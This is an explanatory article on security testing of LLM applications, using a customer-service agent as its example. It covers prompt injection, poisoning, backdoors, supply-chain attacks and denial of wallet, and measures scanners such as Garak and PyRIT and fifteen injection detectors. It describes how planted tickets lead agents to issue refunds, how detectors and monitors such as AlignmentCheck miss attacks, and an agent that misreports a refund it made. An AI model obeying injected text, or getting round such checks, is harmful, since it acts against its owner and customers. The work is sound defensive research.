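# Security testing of deployed language-model applications against adversarial prompts, data poisoning, supply-chain compromise and denial of wallet

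## What is tested in a deployed language-model application, and how

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text by predicting what comes next. Companies build LLMs into products that answer customers, search office files or write code. An LLM application consists of the model, the developer's instructions, the documents it draws on, the tools it can call, the permissions it holds and the filters around it. Many of these applications are agents, which work in steps by calling a tool, reading the tool output and using it to choose the next step.

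Security testers check whether an outsider can make an LLM application do something its owner never intended. Ordinary software can block one large class of such attacks by sending a database its commands and data separately, so that a customer's name can never run as a command. A language model has no such separation, because the developer's instructions, the customer's message and retrieved documents all reach it as one stream of text. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, a software-security vendor, that every mitigation therefore lowers the probability of an attack without reducing it to zero. Anyone who buys or builds a protection then needs measurements of how often it works.

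### Four attacks on a customer-service agent

An online shop might use an agent to handle customer support. The agent searches a knowledge base of policies and old tickets, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends email. It connects to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this purpose. The shop rents the model from a provider that charges for each token, a fragment of a word, that the model reads or writes.

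Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer did not intend. It is direct when a customer types it into the chat, and indirect when it arrives in a document or tool output, such as a ticket filed last week that the agent retrieves today. The latest ranked list of risks to LLM applications from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, OWASP (2026), covers a nearly identical case. A passage quoted in a Japanese column, NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), describes text planted in a support ticket or feedback form, a channel that anyone can write to and the application trusts. The model then acts with its own, higher permissions, so the agent can open a refund system that the person who filed the ticket could not.

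Data poisoning means planting material in training data, or in documents a model retrieves, to change its behaviour. The shop's knowledge base takes in new text every day, and the shop may also train its model further on old conversations, some of which an attacker wrote. A poisoned document can work without containing instructions, for example by stating a false returns policy. Poisoned training data can also leave a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing software, points out that the application usually keeps working, so routine tests pass.

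The shop wrote very little of its own application, and each part from elsewhere is exposed to supply-chain compromise. An SC Media article produced with OWASP lists third-party models, training data, model files and adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model's behaviour) alongside ordinary software packages. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, add plug-ins, the manifests that describe tools to a model, and tokenizers, which split text into the units a model processes. An attacker who alters one of these parts can run code on the shop's servers before any customer uses the application.

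Denial of wallet is an attack that makes the victim pay for large amounts of computation. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one user request can become dozens or hundreds of operations, such as further model calls, queries to outside services, code runs and retries of failed steps. The attacker pays for none of them. An agent caught in a loop can run up the same bill without an attacker.

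These attacks can combine. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes a three-ring diagram in OWASP's 2026 document. Injection, supply chain and poisoning are on the outer ring as entry points, and overconsumption of resources is at the centre, among the harms, so a planted ticket can lead to a ruinous bill. Because attacks can combine, Natanzi and Tang do not treat attack names as exclusive categories. Their example is an injection that travels in a poisoned document and ends in a call to a tool with too many privileges, which a tester could file under any of three headings.

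### Runtime-aware testing

Runtime-aware testing examines the assembled application as it runs, with its real tools, permissions and usage records, rather than the model or source code alone. This matters because, as Natanzi and Tang observe, the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The shop's model might resist most injections in its maker's tests and still pay out a refund, because the shop's ticket tool passes along outsiders' text without marking it as such. Conversely, a model that is easily manipulated does little damage if a person must approve every refund.

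The phrase has no settled definition, and mostly vendors use it. Related phrases are just as loosely defined. Respan sells simulated attacks on the deployed agent, with its prompt, retrieval system and tools attached, which fits the definition above. Meiri (2026), writing for the network company Akamai in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, uses the term runtime protection to mean a filter on live traffic. A September press release from OWASP (2026) presents its new Agent Control Standard as a step from guidance toward "practical runtime enforcement".

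Testing finds weaknesses in an application, while enforcement blocks attacks on it as they happen. Testers choose which attacks to run and when, and a wrong result wastes some of their time. An enforcement tool must classify every real message as it arrives, and its mistakes affect customers. A vendor's performance figure for one of these tasks is therefore poor evidence of performance on the other.

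What a tester can check also depends on their access. Respan says anyone who can hold a conversation with an agent can test it for some of the risks on OWASP's list, but testing for supply-chain compromise and data poisoning requires inspecting the build process, the store of model files and the route by which documents enter. A chat-only campaign against the shop's agent could therefore find no problems without having tested for two of the four attacks. Respan sensibly advises labelling such categories as untested rather than counting them as passed, and a buyer should insist on this.

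### One request through the pipeline

Before its agent answers a customer who wants a refund for a broken kettle, a well-protected shop runs a scanner, a program that looks for weaknesses, over the agent's model files, packages and tool descriptions. Signatures and file hashes (short codes that change if a file changes) are stronger evidence here than a model's documentation, which describes where a file came from but cannot guarantee it. The shop then uses a second scanner to attack a test copy of the agent and record which attacks worked. If too many did, the shop delays the release.

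The customer's message now goes through a guardrail, which checks text going into or out of a model and can block or change it. This guardrail is a detector, which classifies text as an attack or harmless. The message passes, and the model proposes to look up the order. A policy engine, software that allows or refuses an agent's proposed action according to written rules, confirms that the order belongs to this customer. The returned order record includes a delivery note that an outsider typed, so the detector checks the note too.

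Next the model proposes a refund of $40. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, reports that Steve Wilson, who co-led the OWASP list, recommends several controls at this point, including read-only tools where possible, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and anything downstream, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. The policy check doesn't need to recognise an attack, because it would block a $4,000 refund whatever led the model to propose it. For the same reason, it would not catch an attack that stays within the rules, such as one that obtains a $40 refund for a working kettle.

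An output filter then checks the reply for links, images and other people's data before the customer sees it. Links and images matter because some chat windows fetch them automatically, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that an attacker can use the fetch to send data out.

A spending limit applies throughout the pipeline. Capping the number of requests is not enough, because a few very expensive requests can stay under the cap. Cohen, writing for ReversingLabs, lists budgets per user and per session, caps on steps and tool calls, timeouts, and circuit breakers that halt abnormal consumption before it spreads to connected systems. The application also logs each prompt, tool call, refusal and token count. When a reviewer finds a successful attack in the logs, testers add it to the next round of tests, which repeats the whole pipeline.

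| Part of the pipeline | Testing or enforcement | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of components | Testing | Tampering that matches no known pattern |
| Test attacks before release | Testing | Attacks the testers did not think of; backdoors with unknown triggers |
| Detector on messages and tool outputs | Enforcement | Attacks worded to look ordinary |
| Policy check before each tool call | Enforcement | Harmful actions that the rules permit |
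| Output filter | Enforcement | Harm already done through a tool |
| Spending limit | Enforcement | Many small drains, each under the cap |
| Usage records and new test cases | Testing | The first victim |

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it afresh on every run. Instead of adding more gates, he would put the effort into detecting failures quickly and correcting them. This is a good argument against relying on release tests alone. It is weaker against a policy engine, which checks each action the agent proposes and doesn't need to predict it. Learning from failures also requires at least one to happen first, and some, such as a wiped database, do serious damage.

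### Measuring a check

Three rates recur in the published experiments. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that a check flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal. This last rate measures the whole application, because an injection that the detector misses still fails if the model ignores it or the policy engine blocks the resulting action.

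A detector's true-positive and false-positive rates can look excellent even when the detector is nearly useless. Suppose the shop has grown and its agent now reads 100,000 tool outputs a day, 10 of which contain injected instructions. The detector has a true-positive rate of 82% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

- Attacks caught: 0.82 × 10 = 8.2, so about 8.
- False alarms: 0.01 × 99,990 = 999.9, so about 1,000.

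Only about 1 alarm in 120 is real. In general, if *p* is the share of items that are attacks, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = (TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)).

When *p* is one in ten thousand, harmless items far outnumber attacks. Even if the detector caught all 10 attacks, still only 1% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one mistake in some 12,000 harmless items. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, since a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time, compared with 99% for this one.

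Reviewing the 1,000 false alarms at two minutes each would take 33 hours a day. If the detector instead blocks flagged outputs automatically, and a typical conversation involves ten tool outputs, nearly one conversation in ten will have an output wrongly blocked. Shops in that position tend to loosen the threshold, which also lowers the true-positive rate.

The detector misses 18% of attacks, and an attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance of passing, ten attempts would give an 86% chance that at least one passed. Real attempts are not independent, since identical text usually gets an identical verdict, but an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to how the defence behaves, can do better than independent attempts would. Because such an attacker starts with the known attacks and improves on them, a success rate measured on a fixed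 collection of attacks is best read as a lower bound.

Testers cannot reliably calculate how often attacks get past combined defences by multiplying the failure rates of the individual defences. If a detector misses 18% of injections and the model obeys half of the injections it sees, the overall success rate is 9% only if the injections that get past the detector are no more likely than the rest to fool the model. Natanzi and Tang observe that single defences rarely compose, and the only reliable way to get the combined figure is to attack the application with all its defences in place.

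Researchers often evaluate agents in AgentDojo, a public test environment that measures whether an agent completes its user's tasks and whether injected instructions succeed. They need both measures to judge a defence, because an agent that refused to read any tool output would have an attack success rate of zero but would fail at any task that depends on that output.

### The OWASP list and its incident counts

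The figure of 10 injections in 100,000 is invented, and the shop wants the real one. It can start with records of incidents elsewhere. OWASP compiled such a record for the first time for the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, published on August 3. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that classifiers picked out 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, about 14%, had too little detail to use.

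In the final ranking, the vote counts for about 75% and the incidents for about 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leads did not want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgment. The incidents' weight was still enough to shift an entry when votes and incidents differed widely.

| Attack | OWASP's entry | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
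| Adversarial prompts | Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 |
| Supply-chain compromise | Supply Chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Denial of wallet | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 |

Supply chain and poisoning each fell one place because Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third. Excessive Agency covers applications that have more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need, and the votes and incidents were consistent for this entry. Unbounded Consumption rose because of the voters, who according to Help Net Security now give more weight to exhausted resources and costs. Its rank is only a rough guide to concern about denial of wallet, because OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* also covers attacks that take a service offline and attacks that copy a model by querying it at length.

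Voters ranked prompt injection first, though it would not have made the list on incident counts alone. OWASP calls this a "defense effect", arguing that teams defend against injection so heavily that few clean exploits reach a public database, and the count therefore understates the risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes this explanation. Invicti, which sells security testing, goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences work.

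We can't tell from the counts whether that is true. A low number could result from effective defences, but also from attackers who seldom try, victims who never notice, or companies that notice and keep quiet. A vulnerability database mainly records flaws in widely used products, so a shop whose own agent paid out a few false refunds would have little reason to file an entry. Labelling could also lower the count. Injection is a way into a system, while OWASP's diagram places leaked data and exhausted resources at the end of the attack. If a record describes only the leak, a classifier has little reason to label it as injection.

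The defence effect is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. Its main advice is to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone does. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the models' own resistance explains little of the low count. Permissions and policy checks may be containing the injections that succeed, or incidents may be going unrecorded. These two possibilities call for opposite spending decisions.

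Separating them would require knowing how many injections attackers attempted against a known set of applications, how many each layer stopped, and how many did harm. Public incident databases do not record these numbers. Companies have some of them in their usage records, but cannot count attacks that nobody noticed. In a test, the number of attacks is known exactly because the tester planted them.

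## The Garak vulnerability scanner and the reliability of its results

A tester who runs 1,000 attacks must also find out how many worked. Reading 1,000 replies after every software update would be tedious, so scanners use a program to check them. If that program is inaccurate, the scan's results are wrong even if the attacks are good.

Garak is a free scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA that can test a model on the user's own computer, a commercial model or a finished application. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes a library of more than 190 probes, each a set of test prompts aimed at one weakness, such as leaking training data or obeying injected instructions. Garak collects five responses to each prompt by default, since a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. An evaluator then labels each response as a success or a failure for the attacker. (NVIDIA calls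 the evaluator a detector, but it does not screen incoming text as a guardrail does.) Garak's report gives a failure rate for each probe, and a single bad response is enough to mark the probe as failed.

Some evaluators follow rules, such as looking for "I'm sorry" or another phrase typical of a refusal. They are fast and always give the same label to the same text. Other evaluators are language models that read the response and judge whether the attack achieved its goal. These handle unusual wording better, but each label requires a model call.

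PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, relies more on models. One model can attack the target over many turns of conversation while another decides after each turn whether the attack has succeeded. Testers can also combine attacks and rewrite both models' instructions. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, object that this flexibility requires a lot of expertise, though their company, Dreadnode, sells a tool that it says removes that requirement. With Promptfoo, testers describe the target, attacks and grading in a configuration file, which makes a test easy to repeat.

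### Scanning on every software change

Many software teams run automated tests whenever someone changes the code, a practice called continuous integration. The online shop can add a Garak scan to these tests, so that the same probes run whenever it updates the model, rewords an instruction or adds a tool. If the failure rate rises, the shop holds back the release.

Automated scanning is hard to maintain. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, assessed ten security tools for unattended use and gave PyRIT the worst possible score for maintenance because parts of it change between minor releases. They also report that Promptfoo's free tier is limited to 10,000 probes a month, so a team that runs a 1,000-probe scan on every change would use it up in ten changes.

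Comparing each scan with the last one largely cancels out any mistakes the evaluator makes every time, so a jump in the failure rate still indicates that something changed. The mistakes no longer cancel out if the shop switches to a model that refuses in words the evaluator's rules do not list. The failure rate then rises even if the new model refuses just as often. Microsoft's *True/False Scorers* recommends rule-based evaluators for continuous integration because they are cheap, so the scans that run most often tend to use the evaluators most sensitive to wording.

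### Two evaluators, the same responses

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much Garak's results depend on the evaluator. The researchers, who work for Fujitsu, ran 25 of Garak's attack categories against three models: Mistral-Small, Cohere's CommandA and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They used up to 100 prompts per category, repeated each scan three times and set the models to vary their answers as little as possible. This produced about 23,000 prompt-response pairs.

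Two evaluators then labelled the same pairs, so any difference in the results came from how they judged the responses. One was Garak's default for the category, usually a set of rules. The other was a language model, Grok-4.1, with general instructions for recognising a successful attack.

The attack success rate according to an evaluator *E* is

ASR(*E*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *E*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*),

where *N* is the number of attempts, *xᵢ* is a prompt, *yᵢ* is the response to it, and *E*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) is 1 if the evaluator labels the attempt a success and 0 if not. The disagreement between two evaluators is the share of attempts that they label differently:

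*D* = (1/*N*) × Σ **1**[*E₁*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) ≠ *E₂*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)],

where the term after the Σ is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match.

If one evaluator finds 30 successes in 100 responses and the other finds 20, with only 10 in common, they disagree on 30 responses. *D* is then 30%, although their success rates differ by 10 points. Two evaluators can even report the same rate while disagreeing about which attacks worked, and a developer needs to know which attacks worked to fix the weaknesses.

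Disagreement between the evaluators exceeded 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and 50% in six. It ranged from 1.3% in Continuation to 97% in Misleading, which tests for misinformation. Two evaluators labelling by coin toss would disagree about half the time, so random error can't explain 97%. The evaluators in that category seem to have counted opposite outcomes as success.

To find out which evaluator was more often right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in the 22 unstable categories. GPT-5.2 received each probe's goal and followed a fixed procedure without seeing the other labels. Garak's default evaluators matched its labels 72% of the time on average, and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time.

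| Attack category | Default evaluator's match with GPT-5.2 | Grok-4.1's match with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Encoding | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Latent injection | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Leak replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 22 | 72.4% | 89.3% |

Much of the gap comes from the top three rows. In the other 19 categories, Garak's default evaluators average 81% and the language model averages 88%, and the defaults did better in four categories. Because the defaults are very bad in only a few categories, the problem is cheap to reduce. Replacing the few worst evaluators raised the average to 81.9% and added $0.15 to a scan that cost just under $15. Replacing all 22 added $5.25 and gave a slightly lower average than replacing 17.

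The paper also gives a range for each success rate by adding and subtracting the percentage of Grok-4.1's labels that conflict with the verifier's. If Grok-4.1's labels give a success rate of 40% and 80% of them match the verifier's, the range is 20% to 60%. The widest ranges extended 33 percentage points either way. These ranges are worst cases because they assume that every error is in the same direction. Even so, a team that blocks releases when the success rate exceeds a fixed limit could not sensibly apply that rule to a category with a range that wide.

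### How far people checked the labels

All these accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2's labels being correct. To check those labels, the paper's first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. In 10 cases GPT-5.2 found a success where the author found none, and in 4 cases it missed one that the author found.

This check is limited because its only labeller was not independent of the study and it covered only about eight responses per category. Four of the 10 false successes were in Encoding, so the reference labels for that category may be poor. Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 are both language models and may make the same mistakes, which would make Grok-4.1 appear more reliable than it is.

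The main finding, that Grok-4.1 is more accurate than the default evaluators, would hold even if GPT-5.2 were wrong on 7% of all the responses. In the worst case for Grok-4.1, it would share all of those errors and the default evaluators would share none. Its real accuracy would then be 82% and theirs 79%, a lead of 3 points instead of 17.

Several of the same researchers had found the problem two years earlier. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) compared Garak and PyRIT with two other scanners, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval. They sent about 5,000 prompts to four models and labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand. Garak had the widest range of attacks, but its evaluators' error rate reached 37%, while PyRIT's model-based evaluators were the most reliable. One rule counted any reply containing the word "unethical"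 as a refusal, even when the model was agreeing to be unethical. The tools have changed too much since then for the ranking to be useful now.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger gaps in tests of eight kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to make a model produce something it would normally refuse. One kind, which translates requests into less common languages, succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a rule that looked for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% of the time according to a language model that judged whether the replies were specific and convincing. Of the 50 replies the researchers read, 31 simply translated the request back into English.

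Better evaluators exist, but when few attacks succeed, many of the successes they report can be false, just as many of a detector's alerts can be false when attacks are rare. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators with human labels. On a set of 400 responses, the best had an accuracy of 92.3% and counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. Suppose the shop sends its agent 1,000 attacks and 10 succeed. An evaluator with that error rate would add about 57 false successes, so the scan would report a success rate of nearly 7% instead of 1%. The 67 flagged replies are few enough for one person to read, and the shop should have them checked before it delays a release or rewrites the agent's instructions.

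*Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) describes how Microsoft's PyRIT team moved from matching strings to using language models as judges, then spent months collecting several hundred human-labelled examples to test those judges. PyRIT now prints an evaluator's measured accuracy next to the scan results if the team has tested that configuration. This is a sensible step, and buyers could ask other vendors for the same figure.

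### Attempts that nobody could score

An evaluator can't label an attack attempt when the connection fails, a content filter cuts the reply short, or the reply arrives in a format the evaluator can't read. According to issue 2044 in PyRIT's public bug tracker, PyRIT's evaluators recorded such attempts as failed attacks and so under-reported jailbreaks. Noumi and colleagues cite the issue and confirmed the problem in their own evaluation of PyRIT.

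They argue that this makes a target look safer than it is, because a filter is most likely to interrupt a reply when the attack is working. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the evaluator cannot score 30 of the successes and 45 of the failures.

- Counting the unscored attempts as failed attacks gives 70 / 1,000 = 7.0%.
- Leaving them out gives 70 / 925 = 7.6%.
- Counting them all as successes gives 145 / 1,000 = 14.5%.

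The true rate is 10%. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes leaving unscored attempts out of the total in Inspect, the British government institute's testing tool. This is more honest than counting them as failures, but it still gives too low a rate here. The safest approach is to report the number of unscored attempts and the range from 7.0% to 14.5%.

Blocked replies are harder to label, and the right label depends on what the tester wants to know. According to its documentation, PyRIT counts a fully blocked reply as a refusal and sends a partly blocked one to the evaluator. The first rule is right for a test of the whole application, since the customer receives nothing, but in a test of the model alone it would count the filter's block as a refusal by the model.

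The mistake can also produce a perfect score. In Parashar (2025), *Validity of Scan Reports Despite Logged Errors*, a Microsoft moderator advises a customer to treat a scan report as invalid. The report gave an attack success rate of zero in every category, but the logs contained "not found" errors for every category, so the prompts had never reached the target.

### What a clean scan proves

Suppose that all 300 of the shop's test attacks reached the agent, the evaluator made no mistakes, and no attack succeeded. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1% this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and for any higher *p* it is smaller. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. For any scan of *n* independent attempts with no successes, this 95% upper bound is approximately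 3/*n*.

The attempts in a real scan are rarely independent. With Garak's default of five responses per prompt, 300 responses come from only 60 prompts. If the agent nearly always responds the same way to repeats of a prompt, the shop has effectively made 60 attempts, and the limit rises to about 5%.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that even at a success rate of 1% per attempt, 90 independent attempts have about a 60% chance of producing at least one success. They also gave an older model, Llama 2, 50 harmful requests once each, without any jailbreak, and none of their three evaluators found a success. When they collected 100 responses to each unchanged request, the language-model evaluator found a success for half of the requests. A success rate of 0.7% per attempt would be enough to produce that result. The true figure may be lower than half, because some of the replies were incoherent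 or off the subject, and an evaluator checking 100 responses per request has more chances to mistake a failure for a success.

The limit of 1% also applies only to attacks like those in the scan. It doesn't extend to future attacks, because a scanner's library is not a random sample of them and an adaptive attacker will look for whatever the library leaves out. Garak's probes are also public, so a developer can train a model to resist them without making it much more resistant to other attacks. A clean scan is still useful before a release because it can show that the shop has no well-known weakness of the kinds tested.

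### The model and the application around it

Erez and colleagues scanned models without an application around them. This is the easiest kind of scan to set up, but it leaves out the guardrails, tools and permissions that affect whether an attack does harm. A model's refusals are a poor guide to that harm, because a planted request for a refund doesn't look harmful.

Garak can also test a finished application, including its guardrails and tools, and the shop should use it that way, but its prompts remain generic. Noumi and colleagues found that most such tools let the tester describe the target only in a short statement of the objective. The attacks therefore suit a general-purpose assistant and miss the tools, documents and business rules that make a particular application worth attacking. They recommend writing an attacker's profile for each target and using the target's refusals to shape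 the next attempts, but none of the tools they assessed does this automatically. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes a related gap in PyRIT, which has no built-in way to represent an agent's state or permissions.

The evaluator is also a problem when testing agents, because it normally checks only the reply. If the shop's agent issued a fraudulent refund and then wrote that it could not help with refunds, the scan would record a failed attack. The scan would record a success if the agent announced a refund that the policy engine had blocked. A better evaluator model would not help much, because the reply is weak evidence of whether a refund was issued. The shop would do better to plant a ticket in a test copy of its system, let the agent handle it, and then check the payment records for a refund.

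## Fifteen prompt-injection detectors tested on an agent's tool outputs

If the shop plants a ticket in a test copy of its system and no refund follows, the detector may have removed the ticket before the agent could read it. A detector is the easiest protection to add to an agent because it requires no changes to the model or the tools. Companies often choose one by its score on a public test. Liu (2026) compared fifteen detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On* and found that the top detector on a popular test ranked thirteenth on the kind of text an agent reads.

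### From a score to a decision

Most detectors are small language models that a developer has trained further on texts labelled as attacks or as harmless. The model reads a piece of text and produces two numbers, *a* for "attack" and *h* for "harmless". A standard formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*h*).

If the shop's ticket produces *a* = 2 and *h* = −1, its score is 0.95. The detector flags any text whose score reaches a threshold, which is 0.5 by default for many detectors, though some users set it higher. *MAS-Guard* (2026) uses 0.9 for Meta's detector Prompt Guard in its experiments. Either threshold would stop this ticket, but a shop that raised the threshold to 0.97 to reduce false alarms would let it through. Texts that score 0.95 are not necessarily attacks 95% of the time, even though the score looks like a probability.

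Changing a detector's threshold changes both its true-positive rate and its false-positive rate, so comparing two detectors at their default settings is unfair. One may catch more attacks only because it flags more of everything. Researchers often adjust each detector's threshold until it flags 1% of the harmless items, then compare the shares of attacks caught.

### LlamaFirewall's three checks

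Meta's free LlamaFirewall combines a detector with two checks that run later in an agent's work. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues report in *LlamaFirewall* (2025) that Meta uses it in production.

The detector, Prompt Guard 2, scans users' messages and tool outputs before the agent reads them. It targets only explicit attempts to override a model's instructions. The first version of Prompt Guard also targeted subtler attempts to change an agent's goal, but it raised too many false alarms because it didn't take the user's request into account.

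After each step, AlignmentCheck uses a larger language model to read the user's request, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the action it has just chosen, and to check whether that action serves the request. If a customer asks about a kettle and the agent starts collecting other customers' addresses, AlignmentCheck should stop it even if Prompt Guard didn't flag the ticket. Meta doesn't show the checking model the tool outputs directly, since an injection there could mislead it too.

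CodeShield checks the code an agent writes against written rules that describe dangerous patterns. An agent can copy an insecure example from a website even when there is no attacker, and the page would then contain no injection for a detector to flag. On a hand-labelled set of 50 pieces of code per programming language, 96% of CodeShield's alarms were correct and it found 79% of the insecure code. The shop's support agent writes no code, so it would not need CodeShield.

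Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the first two checks on recordings of ten models working through AgentDojo:

| Protection | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 stopped more than half of the successful attacks with almost no downside. AlignmentCheck stopped far more, but it halted about one in ten of the tasks the agents would otherwise have completed, and it adds a call to a large model at every step. Smaller models were a poor substitute for the large one because they halted many more legitimate tasks.

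The two checks also tend to miss the same attacks. Prompt Guard 2 let through 43% of the successful attacks and AlignmentCheck let through 16%. If their misses were independent, the combined attack success rate would be 17.6% × 0.43 × 0.16, or about 1.2%. The measured rate is roughly 40% higher.

These results probably overstate how well LlamaFirewall works. The recordings contained only one type of injection, an explicit instruction of the kind Prompt Guard 2 is built to recognise, and Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that it may do worse against a wider range. They also counted an attack as stopped if either check raised a flag at any point in the recording, even if the flag came after the harmful action.

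Prompt Guard 2 did even better on a private Meta test of direct attacks in English. Its larger model caught 97.5% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 21.2% for the original Prompt Guard. Nobody outside Meta can repeat that test, and it used messages typed to a chatbot rather than the records an agent's tools return.

### Replaying the correct tool calls

Liu wanted to test detectors on those records. This requires tool outputs that are certainly harmless, and text collected from a live agent might not be.

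AgentDojo comes with the sequence of tool calls that solves each of its tasks. Liu ran those calls, without a language model, in a copy of the environment that contained no attacks, so everything the tools returned was harmless. The 97 tasks gave 339 outputs, such as calendar entries, bank transactions and short confirmations.

To create injected outputs, Liu put AgentDojo's own injections wherever an outsider could have written text, reran the same calls and compared each output with its clean counterpart. An output counted as injected if it had changed and as harmless otherwise. Liu had first searched the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo moves line breaks when it formats an output, so the search labelled every output containing one common attack as harmless. Correct detections of that attack would then have counted as false alarms. The comparison gave 432 injected and 585 harmless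 outputs for the main AgentDojo test.

The second test used τ-bench, which simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline and so resembles the shop more closely. Its 675 tasks produced 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench contains no attacks, so Liu took some from InjecAgent, a separate public collection, and added them to product names, which outside sellers write on many marketplaces. This produced 584 injected outputs.

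The third test, BIPIA, is an older collection that developers often use to show that a detector works. It plants instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. Liu used 1,200 harmless items and 2,435 with injected instructions.

All fifteen detectors are models that anyone can download, in some cases after accepting a licence. The study therefore does not cover detectors that companies sell only as an online service. Liu set each threshold using the same harmless items used in the test. This gives the detectors a small advantage, because a real user has to choose the threshold beforehand.

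### A different winner on each test

Eight of the fifteen detectors show the pattern. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold, and the last three give the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
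| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

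A company that chose a detector by its BIPIA results would buy PIGuard, which caught 95.1% of the attacks there but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. Some of these scored as high as any attack. A message that said only that a password had been updated scored 1.00, the maximum. Raising the threshold enough to allow such messages would also allow nearly all the attacks.

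Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent tests. Its rates on AgentDojo match those in the earlier example of 100,000 tool outputs, where only about 1 alarm in 120 was real. Both versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half of the attacks on each agent test with almost no false alarms. This is respectable for such small models, though far below the 97.5% from Meta's private test.

A rank correlation shows how far one test predicts another. For every pair of detectors, it checks whether the same one is ahead on both tests:

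*K* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

When the detectors are ranked by the share of attacks they catch, *K* between BIPIA and AgentDojo is 0.01, so a detector that beats another on BIPIA is about as likely to lose to it on AgentDojo as to beat it again. Between the two agent tests *K* is 0.28, so about 64% of the 105 pairs of detectors keep their order. Prismor and Sheltron nearly swap places between those two tests. With only fifteen detectors, a *K* of 0.28 could be due to chance. A test on somebody else's agent is therefore only weak evidence of how a detector will perform on the shop's own.

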